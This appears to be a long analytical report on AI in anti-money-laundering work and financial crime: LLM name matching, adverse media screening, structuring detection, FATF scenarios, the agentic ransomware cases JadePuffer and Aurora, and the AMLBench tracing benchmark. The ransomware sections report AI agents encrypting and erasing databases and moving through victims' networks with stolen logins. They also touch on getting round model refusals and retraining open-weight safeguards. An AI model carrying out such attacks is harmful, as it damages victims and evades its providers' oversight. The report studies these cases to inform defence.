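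The study measured the methods' speed but not their price. The larger models needed about three minutes for 400 comparisons, or 0.45 seconds each, while the older methods did all 400 in about seven milliseconds. To save time, Allen and Hatfield built a cascade that accepts exact matches immediately, uses an older method to settle pairs that are very similar or very different, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the larger models' average time by 45 percent with practically no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest model halved the time again.

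Even without the cascade, the delay may be manageable. If a bank had to compare a million payments a day with ten candidate names each, one model checking them one at a time would need about 52 days to get through a day's payments. About 52 copies running in parallel could therefore keep up, if the supplier allowed that many requests. Whether this is worth the money depends on prices, which the study doesn't give, and on the staff time saved, which it didn't measure. The study also tested models available by September 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

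OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from many governments into one database, has begun experimenting with a more cautious arrangement. According to its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), conventional software first proposes that entries on two lists refer to the same person or company. One language model then decides whether they match, and another looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the models disagree, a person decides. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but nobody reviews a mistake they both make, so the database may merge an innocent person's entry with a sanctioned namesake's.

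### Searching the news about a customer

Besides checking names against lists, banks search the news and other public sources for signs that a customer has been involved in crime or corruption, a practice called adverse media screening. Keyword searches produce many irrelevant results. For example, a page may contain both a customer's name and the word "fraud" because the customer is a judge. A language model can read the page and determine whether it implicates the customer.

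*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes a system built at the University of Luxembourg that searches the web for a name, retrieves the top ten results and picks out the relevant passages. For each page, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how likely the page is to describe a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the person's activities are. The model then combines these scores into a final score for the risk of doing business with that person.

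The researchers call the system an agent, but its steps run in a fixed order and every customer gets the same questions. It is closer to a script that calls a language model than to an agent that chooses its own next step. The fixed design is probably an advantage in compliance work, where a bank has to explain its decisions to a supervisor.

They tested three models on four groups of people. Prolific computer scientists, who stood in for customers with nothing to hide, received average scores between 0.015 and 0.029. Politicians and others in prominent public positions averaged 0.063 to 0.087, people on financial regulators' watchlists 0.167 to 0.179, and people under US sanctions 0.730 to 0.863.

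The average scores put the groups in the right order, but the sanctioned people and the scientists were easy cases. A web search for a sanctioned person often turns up the sanctions, so a high score may show only that the model can read an announcement. A bank would have found the same person by checking the list. The people on regulators' watchlists are a better test, because a bank might not otherwise know about their fines and bans. Their average scores were much closer to the scientists' than to the sanctioned group's. The averages also don't show how many people a bank would wrongly flag or miss at a given cut-off.

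The system's first question, whether the page describes a person with the customer's name, also has a weakness, because the answer is yes for a page about a criminal with the same name. The researchers allow the search to include extra details such as a date of birth, but tests on well-known scientists, who have many pages about their own work, are unlikely to show how often the system confuses two people. A customer with a common name and almost no presence online would be a harder case.

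### A customer whose name never appears

Suppose a sanctioned Russian factory wants a machine part worth $125,000 from a manufacturer in Italy, and A7 has a trading company in a third country pay for it. The manufacturer's bank screens the trading company, its stated owner and its bank, and correctly finds none of them on the list. Edit distance, a language model and a perfect matching program would all produce the same result, because the factory's name isn't in the data. Lowering the threshold would only add false alarms. The Travel Rule doesn't help either, because the details sent with the payment truthfully identify the trading company as the sender.

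News searches have the same limitation. Nobody has written about a shell company that exists only to pass on other people's payments, so a search finds nothing bad and the company gets a low risk score.

Somebody has to connect the trading company with A7 to stop the payment. The trading company's bank is in the best position to notice something wrong, because it can see where the company's money comes from and ask why a firm with no staff is buying machine parts. FinCEN's action of October 2026 included an alert listing warning signs to help banks recognise such companies. Once the authorities publish a company's name, matching works again for that company, and a more accurate program will catch more spellings of the name.

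Language models may be more useful here for reading documents than for comparing names. Arnold recommends that banks use AI to check trade documents for inconsistencies, such as an invoice for goods that don't fit the buyer's business. This would catch careless forgeries, but an evader can use a similar model to make the documents consistent first. The bank then needs a record that the network didn't write, such as customs data on where the part was delivered. Banks often have no access to such data, and if the buyer pays in advance, the part hasn't left the factory in Italy when the bank has to decide.

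## Splitting payments to avoid reports, and how monitoring finds it

A7 hides who is paying, but launderers can also hide how much they are paying by splitting a large sum into payments too small to attract attention. The United States treats this as a separate crime when the aim is to avoid an official report, and banks have looked for it for decades. FATF warns that AI agents could take over the splitting. Most of the public research on whether monitoring would still catch it uses simulated launderers, which don't learn from their mistakes.

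### The cash rule and the crime of structuring

An American bank must file a currency transaction report with FinCEN whenever someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in coins or banknotes, even if the bank suspects nothing. It checks the identity of the person at the counter, records whose money it is, and files within 15 days, according to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use. Some businesses that handle a lot of cash are exempt.

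Someone with $27,000 in cash might therefore split it into three instalments. Doing this to avoid the report is structuring, even if the money was earned legally. The legal definition covers cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days. FFIEC's *Appendix G* adds that the total need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another law or the splitting is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

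A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid a routine form, which many honest businesses trigger, therefore risks a report that banks file only when something looks wrong.

Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, split cash withdrawals to avoid reports while he was paying a man to keep quiet about past sexual abuse. According to the federal indictment of 2015, he had made fifteen withdrawals of $50,000 by April 2012, when bank staff asked about them. That summer he switched to withdrawals of less than $10,000, and he made at least 106 of them by the end of 2014, for a total of $952,000. He pleaded guilty to structuring and was sentenced to 15 months in prison. Prosecutors didn't claim that the money came from a crime.

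None of the 106 withdrawals required a cash report on its own, but together they showed a change in the customer's behavior. The customer had regularly withdrawn $50,000 at a time and, soon after being asked about it, never again withdrew more than $10,000 at a time. Splitting makes each payment less conspicuous, but it also gives the bank more payments to compare with the customer's earlier activity.

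### How banks add up payments

To decide whether a cash report is due, a bank adds up all the cash it knows one person deposited during a business day at its branches in the country. It totals withdrawals separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report for $11,000. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* shows that these rules and the $10,000 threshold were still in force in mid-August 2026.

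The bank's duty depends on what it knows, and FinCEN has ruled that this includes information in its existing computer systems. The duty can therefore apply even if no employee looked at both deposits.

Split payments are harder to detect across linked companies. Examiners start by presuming that two companies with the same owner are independent, so the bank doesn't automatically add their cash together. It may do so if the companies share staff and an address, or if one company's account repeatedly pays the other's bills. Once it does, it has to keep treating them as one customer.

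Banks don't add up payments across days when deciding whether to file a cash report. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act Manual* (1997) reproduces an official ruling about a hypothetical customer who buys cashier's cheques with cash. The bank need not file a cash report, because the purchases don't exceed $10,000 on any one business day, but it should still report the customer if the pattern suggests structuring. In 1989 the Treasury told banks that they need not build systems to track cash over several days but could not "close their eyes to structuring", according to Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring*. Regulators now expect more. In joint answers with the bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) wrote that a bank's programme should be designed to detect structuring, with the amount of monitoring depending on the bank's risks. Monitoring software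 totals each customer's payments over longer periods and compares them with the customer's history.

The software can't simply flag everyone who stays near the threshold. The examiners' manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, and warns staff not to assume structuring. A restaurant might take in that much cash every few days. FinCEN confirms in its answers that a bank doesn't have to file a suspicious activity report on amounts near $10,000 unless it has some reason to suspect evasion. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that the Treasury's under secretary, John Hurley, called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

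Other evidence can settle whether someone split payments to avoid a report. People sometimes split cash before it reaches the bank by buying money orders in many places. The money orders may arrive with consecutive serial numbers, the same handwriting or the same small stamp.

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Thresholds have moved the other way in parts of the border region. Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Higher thresholds would spare many honest customers from being reported. Trusting older accounts is riskier, because a patient launderer can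 keep an account for years, and Arnold expects AI to make it cheap to keep shell companies in reserve.

AI agents have little to do with the cash rule, since software can't hand over cash. Electronic transfers don't trigger a cash report, although the ban on structuring also covers some record-keeping rules for transfers. Someone who splits electronic payments is mostly trying to avoid detection by the bank's own monitoring, and banks don't publish the settings they use.

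### FATF's scenarios for AI agents

FATF describes four ways professional launderers might use AI. In the first, generative AI produces invoices and other paperwork to explain a chain of transfers. In the second, a launderer sets up AI agents that shop online, gamble, deposit money and schedule small payments through a series of accounts. In the third, agents recruit and manage money mules, spread payments across hundreds of the mules' accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming platforms, using deepfakes to pass identity checks. In the fourth, a specialist at a small company-formation firm has an agent search laws and regulations for countries with weak sanctions controls.

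FATF doesn't say which of the four, or which parts of them, come from real cases. The third reads most like a real case because it gives a monthly sum and a type of platform, but those details would be the same if people and scripts, rather than AI agents, ran the network.

Another passage in the survey suggests that FATF didn't know of a laundering network run by AI agents. It lists "fully automated laundering pipelines operated by AI agents" as a potential risk, under a heading for known unknowns. Money mules, false invoices and deepfakes at identity checks are all documented, but the idea that an agent decides when and where the money moves is conjecture, at least on the evidence FATF has published.

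The scenarios also differ in how much they need an agent. A script can schedule thousands of payments, as the laundering after the October 2026 theft from Binance showed. A language model can write an invoice when someone asks for one, without choosing any further steps.

Managing mules is the task that suits an agent best. Someone has to find them, explain what to do, calm them when the bank calls, and chase those who keep the money. With hundreds of mules who speak several languages, this takes a lot of conversation, which used to require staff. An agent would be cheaper, and police couldn't persuade it to testify. But each mule would have a copy of the agent's messages, so investigators could learn from one arrest how the network gives its instructions.

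### The arithmetic of false alarms

As in sanctions screening, even a good monitoring system produces mostly false alerts. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 accounts, and launderers use 1,000 of them. Its system catches 90 percent of the launderers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. That gives 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.3 percent of the alerts are right.

The table shows a case in which the launderers get better at evasion and the system catches only 60 percent of them, along with two possible changes to the system.

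| Launderers caught | Innocent accounts flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right | Launderers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 100 |
| 60% | 1% | 600 | 9,990 | 5.7% | 400 |
| 90% | 3% | 900 | 29,970 | 2.9% | 100 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% | 100 |

Better evasion quadruples the number of launderers the bank misses, but the total number of alerts falls by less than 3 percent, from 10,890 to 10,590, which staff would hardly notice. The share of correct alerts also drops, but a bank often doesn't learn whether a customer it reported was laundering money, so it can't measure that share reliably.

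The bank could respond by making its system more sensitive. But if it had to flag 3 percent of innocent accounts to catch 90 percent of launderers again, its staff would have almost three times as many alerts to read. If it instead reduced false alarms to 0.1 percent of innocent accounts, nearly half the alerts would identify actual launderers, and staff would have time to investigate each one properly.

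The figure of one launderer in a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the real rate. *AMLNet* (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that at some banks only one transaction in 21,000 involves laundering. If a system caught 90 percent of the laundering transactions at such a bank and flagged 1 percent of the rest, about 0.4 percent of its alerts would be correct.

### Tests on simulated laundering

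Banks can't publish their customers' payments, so researchers often generate artificial ones. AMLNet, from Griffith University in Australia, simulates customers whose spending follows Australian household statistics and makes some of them launder money in ways that AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, has described. The paper calls the simulated customers agents, but they follow preset rules and don't use a language model. The simulation produced 1,090,173 transactions over 195 days, including 1,745 laundering transactions.

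A conventional machine-learning system then found 97 percent of the laundering, and 84 percent of the transactions it flagged were in fact laundering. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the system would raise only about 320 false alerts, or 0.03 percent of the legitimate transactions.

There are good reasons to doubt that a bank would get this result. Huda and colleagues adjusted the simulation until several measures, including detection rates, reached their targets. They also used the detection results to confirm that the laundering they had inserted was detectable, so the test partly measures how easy they made it to detect. The simulated launderers also follow known patterns, and the detector looks for signs of those same patterns.

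The paper's score for agreement with AUSTRAC's expectations is also generous. It compares how often six kinds of suspicious behaviour occur in the dataset with the expected ranges, and gives half a point even when a frequency falls outside its range. Three of the six fall outside, so the dataset scores 75 percent. It would have scored 50 percent if all six had.

To check whether their method works elsewhere, the researchers retrained their system on part of SynthAML, a synthetic dataset modelled on Danish banking. It found 72 percent of the laundering there, and 67 percent of its alerts were correct. This result is fairer but still optimistic for a bank, because the system had learned from SynthAML's own labelled examples. Detection would be harder for a bank that bought a system trained on someone else's data.

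In the simulation, information about links between accounts and about timing mainly helped to clear innocent customers, which is where banks have the most to gain. This finding is more likely to carry over to real banks. When the researchers removed the information about links, the share of alerts that were correct fell from 84 to 77 percent, but the system still found 96 percent of the laundering. Removing the information about timing had a similar effect.

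Language models can also read payment networks directly. Pirmorad (2025), in *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection*, took transactions from a synthetic IBM dataset and described each one in text, along with the surrounding accounts and payments. OpenAI's GPT-4o received twelve worked examples, eight suspicious and four innocent, and then classified 2,000 new cases, half of them laundering. It was right 63.7 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

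That accuracy would be useless for screening a whole bank. The model found 67.7 percent of the laundering but, judging by the other reported figures, also flagged about 40 percent of the innocent cases. If one case in a thousand were laundering, only about one alert in 600 would be right. For one alert in ten to be right, the model would have to flag no more than about 0.6 percent of innocent cases while still finding as much of the laundering.

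Because of the cost, Pirmorad proposes instead that a simpler program sort the cases first and send only the doubtful ones to the language model, which would also write an explanation for staff. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the test let the model follow money through accounts at other banks, which a real bank mostly can't do.

*KnowFeat* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent built on a language model to design measurements for a conventional detector, rather than to judge customers itself. One such measurement is the balance between a wallet's incoming and outgoing payments. The agent draws on regulators' warning signs, detection rules, expert opinions and evidence from 309 court judgments, then writes code for each measurement and tests whether it helps.

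The laundering test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the detector already had an AUC of 0.9997 on the 200,000 synthetic digital-currency transactions. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen laundering transaction gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 1 is perfect. Adding the agent's four new measurements left the AUC at 0.9997. The share of laundering the detector found fell slightly, from 96.5 percent to 96.1 percent, although each measurement had passed a test that required this share to rise. On real Bitcoin transactions, AUC rose from 0.9981 to 0.9982.

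The agent may be more useful for its records. It notes which rules or cases inspired each measurement and how the measurement performed. Staff at the Postal Savings Bank of China said these records cut the time to review a measurement from two or three hours to between 15 and 30 minutes. The feedback was informal, and one of the paper's authors works in the department that gave it. Still, a bank has to be able to explain its detector to a supervisor, and the time saved doesn't depend on whether the synthetic data are realistic.

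### Launderers who adapt

The launderers in these three studies do not change their behaviour after the detector catches them. AMLNet comes closest, but human experts revise its launderers' rules between runs. High scores in such tests therefore show how well a detector finds the laundering its designers already had in mind.

FATF suggests that criminals could train AI on published warning signs, or on large collections of ordinary payments, to make their own transactions look normal. Both people and models can easily learn the published signs. Imitating ordinary payments is harder because it requires data on how customers behave, which criminals may have to steal. Even if they imitated a company's payroll perfectly, there would be no real employees paying tax and buying groceries.

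An evader's AI would also have trouble learning from experience. Since suspicious activity reports are secret, a launderer whose payment goes through can't tell whether the bank noticed nothing or has already reported it to the authorities. A closed account is a clearer signal, but it comes late and usually without an explanation. Someone with a stolen copy of the bank's monitoring software could avoid this problem by testing payments on it privately, so banks have to protect the software as carefully as their customers' data.

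Researchers could learn something about how launderers adapt, without simulating it, by training a detector on older real transactions and testing it on newer ones. Any decline in performance would include the effect of whatever launderers had changed in the meantime. You et al. had real Bitcoin data but split it at random, so their detector trained on transactions from the same period as the test transactions.

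FATF recommends continuous red-teaming, in which a bank's own testers try to get past its detectors. This would be the most direct test, but it requires building the kind of evader banks worry about. AMLNet's developers ask users not to design evasion scenarios with their data without proper oversight, and a bank that finds a way past its own system has good reason not to publish it.

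## What AI agents have been shown able to do

Criminals have less reason than banks to avoid building AI agents that break rules. But in the cases security firms documented in 2026, the agents mostly broke into computers, and there is little sign that they handled the proceeds.

### JadePuffer's first attack

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the victim has to pay for the key. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 1 July 2026) describes what the cloud security firm Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent. JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the attacker, not the agent.

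The attacker got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent then searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets before attacking its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and erased entire databases. During the attack, it sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code.

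There is good evidence that a language model was choosing these steps. JadePuffer's agent read its errors, unlike the software that laundered the money stolen from Binance in October 2026, which retried failed payments without changing anything. When the agent couldn't log in to an administrator account it had just created, it took 31 seconds to find a likely cause and send code that deleted the account and created it a different way. Its code was full of comments explaining each action in ordinary language, which people rarely write in code they will use once. The agent also reacted to a text planted on the target in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

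People did more of the work than Clark's report suggests when it says that the model drove the operation "end-to-end". In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent also had an administrator's database password that it hadn't found during the attack. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password in an earlier break-in, while Clark's report says only that its origin is unknown.

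### Getting paid

The agent carried out the extortion badly. It generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying.

The attacker might not have received the ransom even if the victim had paid. The ransom note gave a bitcoin address that Bitcoin's developer documentation uses as an example, so a language model could easily have reproduced it from its training data. The address works and has received about 46 bitcoin, and someone has moved every deposit on immediately. Clark can't tell whether the address came from the agent or the operator. If it came from the agent, a victim who paid would have sent the ransom to a stranger.

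*The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (TRM Labs, 2026) concludes from this case that running an attack autonomously and making money from one remain separate problems, and that JadePuffer solved only the first. They are separate problems, but the case is weak evidence that the second is hard for an agent, because saving a key and generating a bitcoin address are both easy. Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel blames the operator, who "appears unskilled" and let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the key (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*).

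The attacker corrected the worst mistake within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), published on 20 July, describes how the attacker returned to the same Langflow server with a new ransomware program. This program encrypts its encryption key with a public key, so whoever holds the matching private key can recover the files. In the new ransom note, the attacker tells victims to send an email and promises payment instructions and the decryption key within 48 hours. The attacker still had no payment website, but victims can pay without one.

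ZeroFox, another security firm, believes the operator learned from the mistake and corrected it deliberately. That seems likely, although a coding model asked to write proper ransomware might well have included recoverable keys without being told to, since established ransomware works that way.

Neither of Clark's reports describes a victim who paid. JadePuffer therefore never reached the point at which laundering begins, so the case provides no evidence of how well an agent would launder money. It also doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. The case may not be typical, because investigators can recognise an agent more easily when its code contains explanations of what it is doing and it fails to save the key. An agent working for a competent gang might leave fewer signs.

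### A gang that did collect

A ransomware gang called Aurora, or Aur0ra, used AI agents and also got paid. On a server that anyone could read, the security firm CloudSEK (2026) found the working files of one of the gang's affiliates, an attacker who uses its ransomware in return for a share of the ransoms. Between April and July 2026, the affiliate broke into more than twenty organisations in nine countries and used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, in Russian to plan attacks.

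The files included a key that let CloudSEK read a finished negotiation with one victim, who had agreed to pay. The wallet the affiliate named for payment held 7 bitcoin when CloudSEK checked, and CloudSEK thought this more likely came from several ransoms than from one. CloudSEK and TRM Labs then traced two confirmed ransom payments and two probable ones. Each payment was first split in two, in a different ratio each time, ranging from 21/79 to 46/54. CloudSEK's human sources explained that affiliates negotiate their share for each victim.

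Most of the money then came together again at two groups of addresses before moving to a few cash-out points. One payment went straight to cash-out through a peel chain. The gang evidently had a working laundering network that handled money from several victims, and nothing in the traced payments required a language model.

CloudSEK mentions AI only in connection with planning attacks. The omission of laundering is more informative than it would usually be, because the exposed files included the affiliate's conversations with Cursor, where a request for help with laundering might have appeared. But the affiliate may also have used other tools, and other people may have laundered the money on computers that CloudSEK never saw.

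The security firm Sophos recovered more of the gang's Cursor records in late August. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the records show operators giving agents stolen logins and a target. The agents then mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little further instruction. In some networks, the agents gained control of the system that manages all users and computers, and three of those victims later appeared on the gang's website. People still did the initial break-ins and launched the ransomware.

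None of this gives a success rate for the agents. The affiliate CloudSEK studied got deep access at seventeen organisations, but did much of the work with ordinary hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that a third firm, Gambit Security, studied an agent used against ten victims and found that the agent did not always achieve its objectives. Markovic notes that Gambit and CloudSEK apparently worked from the same exposed files, so their reports are not two independent cases.

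In the Aurora attacks, people made the larger decisions and software carried them out, much as Elliptic inferred for the Binance laundering. Unlike the software in the Binance case, Aurora's could work out for itself how to get from one machine to the next.

### How TRM Labs scores criminals' use of AI

Single cases can't show how widespread a practice is. TRM's index, published on 17 August 2026, is an attempt to measure this across four kinds of crypto crime: scams, hacks, ransomware and drug sales. Its overall score rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026.

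TRM scores each kind of crime from 0 to 100 on three components. Prevalence is the share of known activity linked to AI. Lifecycle breadth is how many of five stages (targeting, deception, execution, laundering and cash-out) show evidence of AI use. Sophistication runs from basic generated text to autonomous systems. TRM doesn't state the weights it uses to combine the three. Where it can't measure AI use directly, it relies on its specialists' judgement.

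The score combines prevalence, breadth and sophistication, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that 54 percent of crypto crime involves AI, and the score could nearly double, as it has since 2024, without criminals using AI twice as much. Suppose that the three components had equal weight and that a type of crime scored 30 for prevalence, 40 for breadth (two stages out of five) and 50 for sophistication, giving an overall score of 40. If investigators then published one convincing case of AI use at a third stage, breadth would rise to 60 and the overall score to almost 47, although hardly any more criminals would be using AI.

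TRM Labs counts a capability in a given year only if a dated source shows that it existed by then. This prevents hindsight from inflating the early scores, but it also makes the index depend on how much people publish. Security firms were looking much harder for criminal use of AI in 2026 than in 2024, which probably explains some of the rise in the index.

The evidence on scams, the highest-scoring crime, may miscount how often swindlers use AI. TRM reports that the share of scam reports in which AI was part of the scam has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. This includes scams that only use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading" bots, which a swindler can sell without using any AI. But the count could also be too low, because many victims never learn that they were talking to a chatbot.

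The index's total is a very limited measure of laundering, because laundering and cash-out are only two of the five stages in one of its three components. Better phishing and deepfakes could raise the index a long way without any change in how criminals move their money. More attacks also don't necessarily bring in more money. TRM counted 21 percent more active ransomware groups in 2025 than in 2024, but total ransom payments stayed flat or fell.

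### Why TRM sees no AI in ransomware laundering

In its chapter on ransomware, TRM writes that it has not yet seen AI used to launder the proceeds on-chain, which means moving coins between addresses and blockchains. It thinks this is probably because swap services, bridges and mixers have already automated this step, so AI would add little. TRM sees the bottleneck as turning crypto into ordinary money, which requires networks of money mules and accounts that pass KYC checks.

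This explanation fits the other evidence well. Elliptic found a script and no sign of AI agents in the first days of the Binance laundering, even though one would expect criminals to use their best tools on a theft of more than $6 billion. TRM makes the weaker claim that, in hacks generally, laundering has changed far less than the methods of breaking in. It reports no evidence of AI in laundering or cash-out for the drug trade.

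Someone who read only TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* would probably come away more worried. The article calls layering "particularly susceptible to automation" and describes agents that could split funds, choose bridges according to market conditions and change their routes to avoid detection. It presents this as a risk and names no case in which it happened. It also acknowledges that ordinary scripts already make layering faster. The two publications are compatible if agents could do the job but offer launderers little that scripts don't.

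TRM sells tracing software to governments and financial institutions, and the article concludes that crime using AI requires defences using AI. The company therefore has a commercial reason to make criminal AI sound advanced, which makes its statement that it has seen no AI in on-chain laundering more believable. But it also has a commercial reason to reassure customers that stolen funds remain traceable, and the same statement helps it do so.

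The larger difficulty is that TRM might not recognise the use of AI even if it occurred. JadePuffer's agent was identifiable from comments in its code, but the ledger shows only payments. An agent that adapted quickly to failed swaps or frozen addresses might leave a recognisable pattern of timing, but one that wrote a script and let it run would not.

Investigators can have trouble determining what role an AI model played in an attack, even when they can see every command. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu describes a ransomware attack on schools in September 2026 in which the security firm Bitdefender suspected a language model was used. The attacker's retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart regardless of how much had changed between them, while new tasks took minutes to begin. A person rewriting commands by hand would normally take longer to make larger changes. Baciu concluded that a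 person probably chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. But Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's machine, so it couldn't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands back and forth.

TRM's method also misses activity off the blockchain. The company calls on-chain trends a reasonable proxy for AI's effect on crime more broadly, but a forged invoice sent to a bank or a chatbot that manages money mules leaves no trace on a public ledger. Language models seem most useful to launderers for tasks like these, so finding no sign of AI on the ledger is weak evidence that launderers aren't using it this way.

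### Willingness, skill and access

An AI agent can launder money only if the model will do it, is good enough at the work, and has the accounts, partners and cash it needs. People often report a finding about one of these conditions as if it settled the others.

Tests of harmful behaviour usually measure a model's willingness by its refusal rate and its skill by its completion rate. Refusals also lower the completion rate, however, so it can understate skill. If a model gets 100 laundering tasks, refuses 80 and completes 15 of the remaining 20, its completion rate is 15 percent, but it completed 75 percent of the tasks it attempted. If the refused tasks were no harder than the others, a criminal with a version of the model that never refused could expect a completion rate closer to 75 percent.

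The Aurora attacks show that safeguards don't reliably stop a determined user. Sophos found that the gang began almost exclusively with Anthropic's models and later added models from xAI, Moonshot and Cursor. Sophos suggests the gang made the change because it had moved on from building tools to carrying out break-ins. Refusals might also explain the change, but how often the models refused isn't known.

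Safeguards also help less when nothing in the request looks wrong. A company treasurer and a launderer may make the same request, such as asking an agent to move a stablecoin to another blockchain. TRM Labs points out that an agent told only to find the best return could route money through a sanctioned service without anyone intending it. Testing whether an agent will knowingly commit crimes would not reveal this risk.

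Criminals have even less reason to worry about refusals with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain these models to change their safeguards, and no company sees the requests or can close the account. Moonshot publishes the weights of many of its models, but the Aurora gang ran its attacks through Cursor, so it probably used a hosted version. The case is therefore not evidence of what criminals do with modified models. Open-weight models tend to be somewhat weaker than the best commercial ones, though this may not matter much for routine crime. JadePuffer used no new techniques, and some of the flaws it exploited were years old.

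A criminal can also use a stolen key to run a commercial model on someone else's account, and the account's owner gets the bill. JadePuffer's agent looked for keys to the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CyberScoop mentions these keys alongside evidence that several models took part in the attack, but stealing a key to a model doesn't show that the model ran the attack. If criminals use stolen keys, an AI company's records will first lead investigators to the key's owner, who is another victim.

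Agents have shown that they can pursue a goal through a long series of technical steps and recover from errors. That ability should carry over to moving coins, where a failed payment produces an error message within seconds or minutes. It carries over less well to dealing with banks, which may not tell customers that they are under suspicion. Some crypto mistakes also can't be undone. An agent can fix a failed login in half a minute, but it can't retrieve coins it has sent to an address it misremembered from a manual, which is the kind of mistake JadePuffer's agent may have made.

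The agents in these cases depended on people most for access. Aurora's operators gave the agents stolen logins, and JadePuffer's operator gave the agent servers and probably a password. A launderer could likewise give an agent existing exchange accounts, but someone would have to obtain them first.

AI may also help criminals get through identity checks. TRM has seen sellers offer generated identity documents and ways to pass liveness checks, both for opening accounts and for getting frozen crypto released. One seller advertised a one-year deepfake package for about $3,000. The advertisements don't show that the products work, and TRM gives no success rate, but the sellers are targeting what TRM considers the real bottleneck.

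Criminals can also buy access from other criminals. An attacker with no contacts could have used a laundering service like AudiA6 as easily as a well-connected one, and an agent's operator could use a similar service without knowing any mules or brokers. The service would still have to recruit them, and it would need many more if agents made successful attacks much more common.

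## AI agents as investigators of stolen funds

Tracing stolen coins from one address to the next on a public blockchain is similar to what Aurora's agents did when they followed leads from one machine to the next inside a victim's network. Researchers have tested agents on past thefts, and the agents did well on most small cases but missed nearly everything in the largest.

### How AMLBench works

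*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 crypto thefts and other incidents from 2018 to 2025, which together involve 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain. The smallest case has 32 transfers and the largest, the Bybit theft, has 2.62 million. The records include ordinary payments by the accounts involved, so the agent has to work out which transfers are part of the laundering.

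The agent starts with a time window and between 1 and 93 known transfers. Most of these show stolen money arriving in the thieves' accounts, and in some cases one shows where money turned up later. The agent can then call tools for up to 50 rounds. Four tools retrieve records, such as everything an account has sent or received. Four others suggest patterns, such as a swap or a payment split among several accounts, which the agent should check against the records. When the agent decides to stop, it submits a list of the transfers it considers part of the laundering, and a program compares the list with labels the agent never sees.

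In the 2021 theft from Vulcan Forged, for example, the agent started with eight incoming transfers of a token called PYR and one later transfer of ether. It found an account that was passing PYR on, looked up the other transfers in the same transaction, and saw ether coming back. This showed that the PYR had been swapped for ether, so the agent followed the ether. It submitted 712 transfers, including 703 beyond the nine it started with, and all of them matched the labels. It left out some outgoing payments because the stolen money had mixed with other money and it couldn't confirm the connection.

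### Measuring a trace

Suppose the labels mark 200 transfers in a case as laundering. The agent's searches return 150 of them, along with many irrelevant records. It submits 120 transfers, and 108 of those are among the 200.

| Measure | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct transfers with all those submitted | 108/120 = 90% |
| Recall | Correct transfers with all those labelled | 108/200 = 54% |
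| Coverage | Labelled transfers the agent saw with all those labelled | 150/200 = 75% |
| Retention | Correct transfers submitted with labelled ones seen | 108/150 = 72% |

Recall equals coverage times retention, here 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54. An agent can therefore miss a transfer either by never seeing it, as with 50 of the 200 in the example, or by seeing it and leaving it out, as with another 42. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score, F1, which is low if either is low. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 67.5 percent here.

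### Results on 24 cases

With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent averaged 80.82 percent precision, 84.73 percent coverage and 59.74 percent recall. Its median precision was 95 percent, so in a typical case nearly everything it submitted was correct.

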